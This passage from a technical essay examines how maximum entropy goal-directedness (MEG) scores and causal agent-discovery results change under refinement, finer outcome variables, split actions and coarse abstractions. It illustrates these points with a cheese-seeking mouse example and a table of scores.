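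Derrick and colleagues repair the result by adding a progress condition that forbids an endless series of unmatched steps. Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022), in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient*, give a weaker condition that holds exactly when strong observational refinement does. The correction matters for goal-directedness because, without it, refinement may not preserve hyperliveness properties, which include thresholds on MEG when starting conditions are unlimited.

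### The cost of settling choices early

Strong refinement can be difficult or impossible to achieve. When the specification consists of single-step operations, strong refinement is equivalent to *strong linearizability*, which requires that the order in which operations appear to take effect grow only at the end, so that later events can't revise it. *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya, 2025) proves that some common objects can't be implemented this way from widely available operations.

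Linearizable queues shared by four or more processes can be built from operations such as reading, writing and swapping values. But no strongly linearizable queue built this way can guarantee that some operation finishes whenever processes keep taking steps.

In the proof, three processes each add an item and a fourth removes one. Once any of the three has finished adding, strong linearizability fixes which item the fourth will get. This in effect settles a race between the processes, which the available operations aren't powerful enough to guarantee. A stronger operation, compare-and-swap, is sufficient, but Attiya describes it as resource-intensive and dependent on the hardware.

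Attiya and Enea suggest refining a weaker specification instead. For example, one object lets a program read a whole array while other threads change it. The usual specification takes a single instantaneous snapshot, while the one they propose takes several and may return any of them. The implementation strongly refines this specification, but engineers then have to prove that the hyperproperties they want hold despite the extra freedom. For the mouse, this would mean specifying from the start that it may wait until it has seen the cheese. Any limit on its MEG would then have to hold for the cheese-seeker too.

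### Finer outcomes

When a refinement uses finer variables, the new traces record different things from the old ones, so they aren't a subset of them and we need a rule for matching the two. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco et al., 2019) studies such rules for compilers, which translate programs into a lower-level language. It requires every trace of the compiled program to match some trace of the original, and works out what each property of the original guarantees about the compiled program. The guarantee depends heavily on the matching rule. For example, if the rule matches every trace with every other, any compiler counts as correct.

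They extend this approach to subset-closed hyperproperties such as noninterference, but finer observations weaken the guarantee. A compiled program may reveal a secret through a side channel, such as its running time, that the original traces don't record. Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems*, consider refinements whose extra variables let an observer learn more. A mouse that always turns right, but hurries when it sees cheese there, would look indifferent to the cheese until someone recorded its speed.

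For MEG, a finer description of the outcome can't lower the score when the goal is unknown. This follows from MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate variables, mentioned earlier. Let $\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)$ be the highest score for decisions $D$ over all utility functions of the target $T$. If variables $S$ screen off $D$ from $T$, meaning that once we know $S$, the decisions carry no further information about $T$, then

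$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \leq \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

The proof turns each utility function of $T$ into one of $S$.

1. Take any utility function $\mathcal{U}^T$, and give each value $s$ the utility that we can expect from it: $\mathcal{U}^S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,\mathcal{U}^T(t)$.
2. Because $S$ screens off the decisions, $P(t \mid s)$ is the same for every policy. Both utility functions therefore give every policy the same expected utility.
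3. They also have the same maximum-entropy policies, since those depend only on entropy and expected utility.
4. Every predictor available for $T$ is therefore available for $S$, and the best predictor for $S$ is at least as good. (The last line of MacDermott and colleagues' proof prints this inclusion backwards.)

They conclude that we needn't look far into the future for evidence of a goal, because a system directed at next week's outcome must look at least as directed at tomorrow's. This holds only if tomorrow's outcome includes everything relevant to next week's. If a mouse sees the cheese and goes to it, its final square alone doesn't screen off its move from success, because we can also infer from the move where the cheese was. If the cheese is on each side equally often, the mouse scores 0.69 for getting the cheese and 0 for its final square.

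Suppose $T$ is a coarser version of $S$, so that the value of $S$ determines the value of $T$. The theorem applies, but its inequality also follows directly. Every utility function of $T$ is also a utility function of $S$, so refining the target only adds candidates. If we fix one utility function and rewrite it in terms of finer variables, the score doesn't change.

For example, suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese when the cheese is on the left, but flips a coin when it is on the right. The mouse gets the cheese 75% of the time, so it scores 0.13 if the target is whether it gets the cheese. If the target also includes where the cheese was, a utility function can reward only getting the cheese on the left. Of the policies that maximize this utility, the mouse's own has the highest entropy, and the score rises to 0.35. No target can give this mouse a higher score, because nothing can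 predict its moves better than its own action probabilities. The score would still be 0.35 if the target were the observation and the move themselves, but it would then measure only how predictable the mouse is.

The higher score could mean that the mouse cares only about cheese on the left, or equally that it sees poorly on one side. High scores for fine targets are therefore weak evidence. A score of 0 for a fine target is more informative, since it implies a score of 0 for every coarser version of that target.

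### Splitting actions

Refining the actions can raise or lower the score. Suppose we give the mouse two moves, "towards the cheese" and "not towards it", and then split "not towards it" into moving away, staying put and running in circles. A mouse that always goes to the cheese now picks the one right move out of four instead of out of two. Its score doubles from $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, although its behaviour hasn't changed. If we instead split the right move into three equally good ones, such as approaching at different speeds, the score falls to $\ln 4 - \ln 3 \approx 0.29$.

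The table gives the scores for mice of different ability. How a mouse divides its moves among equally good options makes no difference.

| Probability of getting the cheese | Two moves, one right | Four moves, one right | Four moves, three right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.55 |

A mouse that gets the cheese half the time does no better than chance if it has two moves and one of them is right. If it has four moves and only one is right, moving at random would succeed a quarter of the time, so the same mouse seems to pursue the cheese. If three of the four moves are right, moving at random would succeed three quarters of the time, so the mouse seems to avoid the cheese.

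MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may depend on how finely we describe decisions. Dividing the score by its upper bound would give the perfect cheese-seeker 1 whether it has two moves or four, as long as only one is right, but 0.21 if three of four moves are right. The undivided score stays the same for every mouse if we split each move into the same number of equally good variants, because the log-probabilities from the predictor and the uniform guess then fall by the same amount.

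A more general remedy would replace the uniform guess with a fixed reference distribution and measure a policy's randomness relative to it. Splitting a move would then divide that move's reference probability among its parts. If "towards the cheese" keeps a reference probability of one half, a mouse that always goes there scores 0.69 no matter how many wrong moves there are. But someone would have to justify the reference distribution, and the uniform one is at least simple.

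Orseau and colleagues' probability that a system is an agent also depends on the list of possible actions. In the earlier example, a mouse went to the cheese in all 20 trials, ten on each side, and was an agent with probability 0.85. With four possible moves instead of two, the goal still gives the mouse's moves probability 1/21. But the device mixture spreads its probability over more rules, so the probability it gives those moves falls from 1/121 to 1/81,796, and the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 0.9997.

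### When coarse and fine models agree

A coarse causal model can summarise a fine one faithfully and still lead to a different conclusion about agency. To call the coarse model an *abstraction* of the fine one, we commonly require that interventions match. Intervening in the fine model and then summarising the result should give the same outcome as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model.

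Two graphs of the same system can match on interventions and still give different agents. In the actor-critic system, agent discovery finds two agents in the detailed graph but one in the graph without the critic.

The algorithm can also miss an agent when the model is coarse. The mouse on the ice changes its rule from "go right" to "go left" when the ice starts reversing the mouse's moves. If the model records only whether the mouse moves, the mouse's rule seems to stay the same, and the algorithm finds no decision.

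Leaving out what a policy observes can have the opposite effect. If a model of a cheese-seeking mouse with a frozen policy omits the cheese's position, the mouse's probability of going left rises and falls with the probability that the cheese is on the left, so the frozen policy appears to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues' example of a model written with and without mechanism variables relies on a similar change in the role of the cheese's position.

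The same omission that makes agent discovery classify a frozen policy as an agent also lowers the mouse's MEG. In the coarse model, if the cheese is equally often on each side, the mouse gets it half the time whichever way an intervention sends it. No policy can do better than another, so the score falls from 0.69 to 0, even though the mouse always goes to the cheese.

Agreement is easier to get when the omitted variables lie between the decision and the outcome. For a single decision and a known utility function, MEG depends only on the policy, what the policy observes, and the expected utility of each action after each observation. We can therefore leave out every intermediate variable without changing the score. With several decisions, we can still leave out the intermediate variables that the policy doesn't observe.

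For agent discovery, the two models agree on whether a rule adapts if the coarse model keeps everything the policy observes and the mechanisms the experimenter varies, and merges two actions only if the rule never switches between them. The coarse rule then changes exactly when the fine rule does. For the models to agree also on what the rule adapts for, the coarse model has to keep the utility and any other component that adapts.
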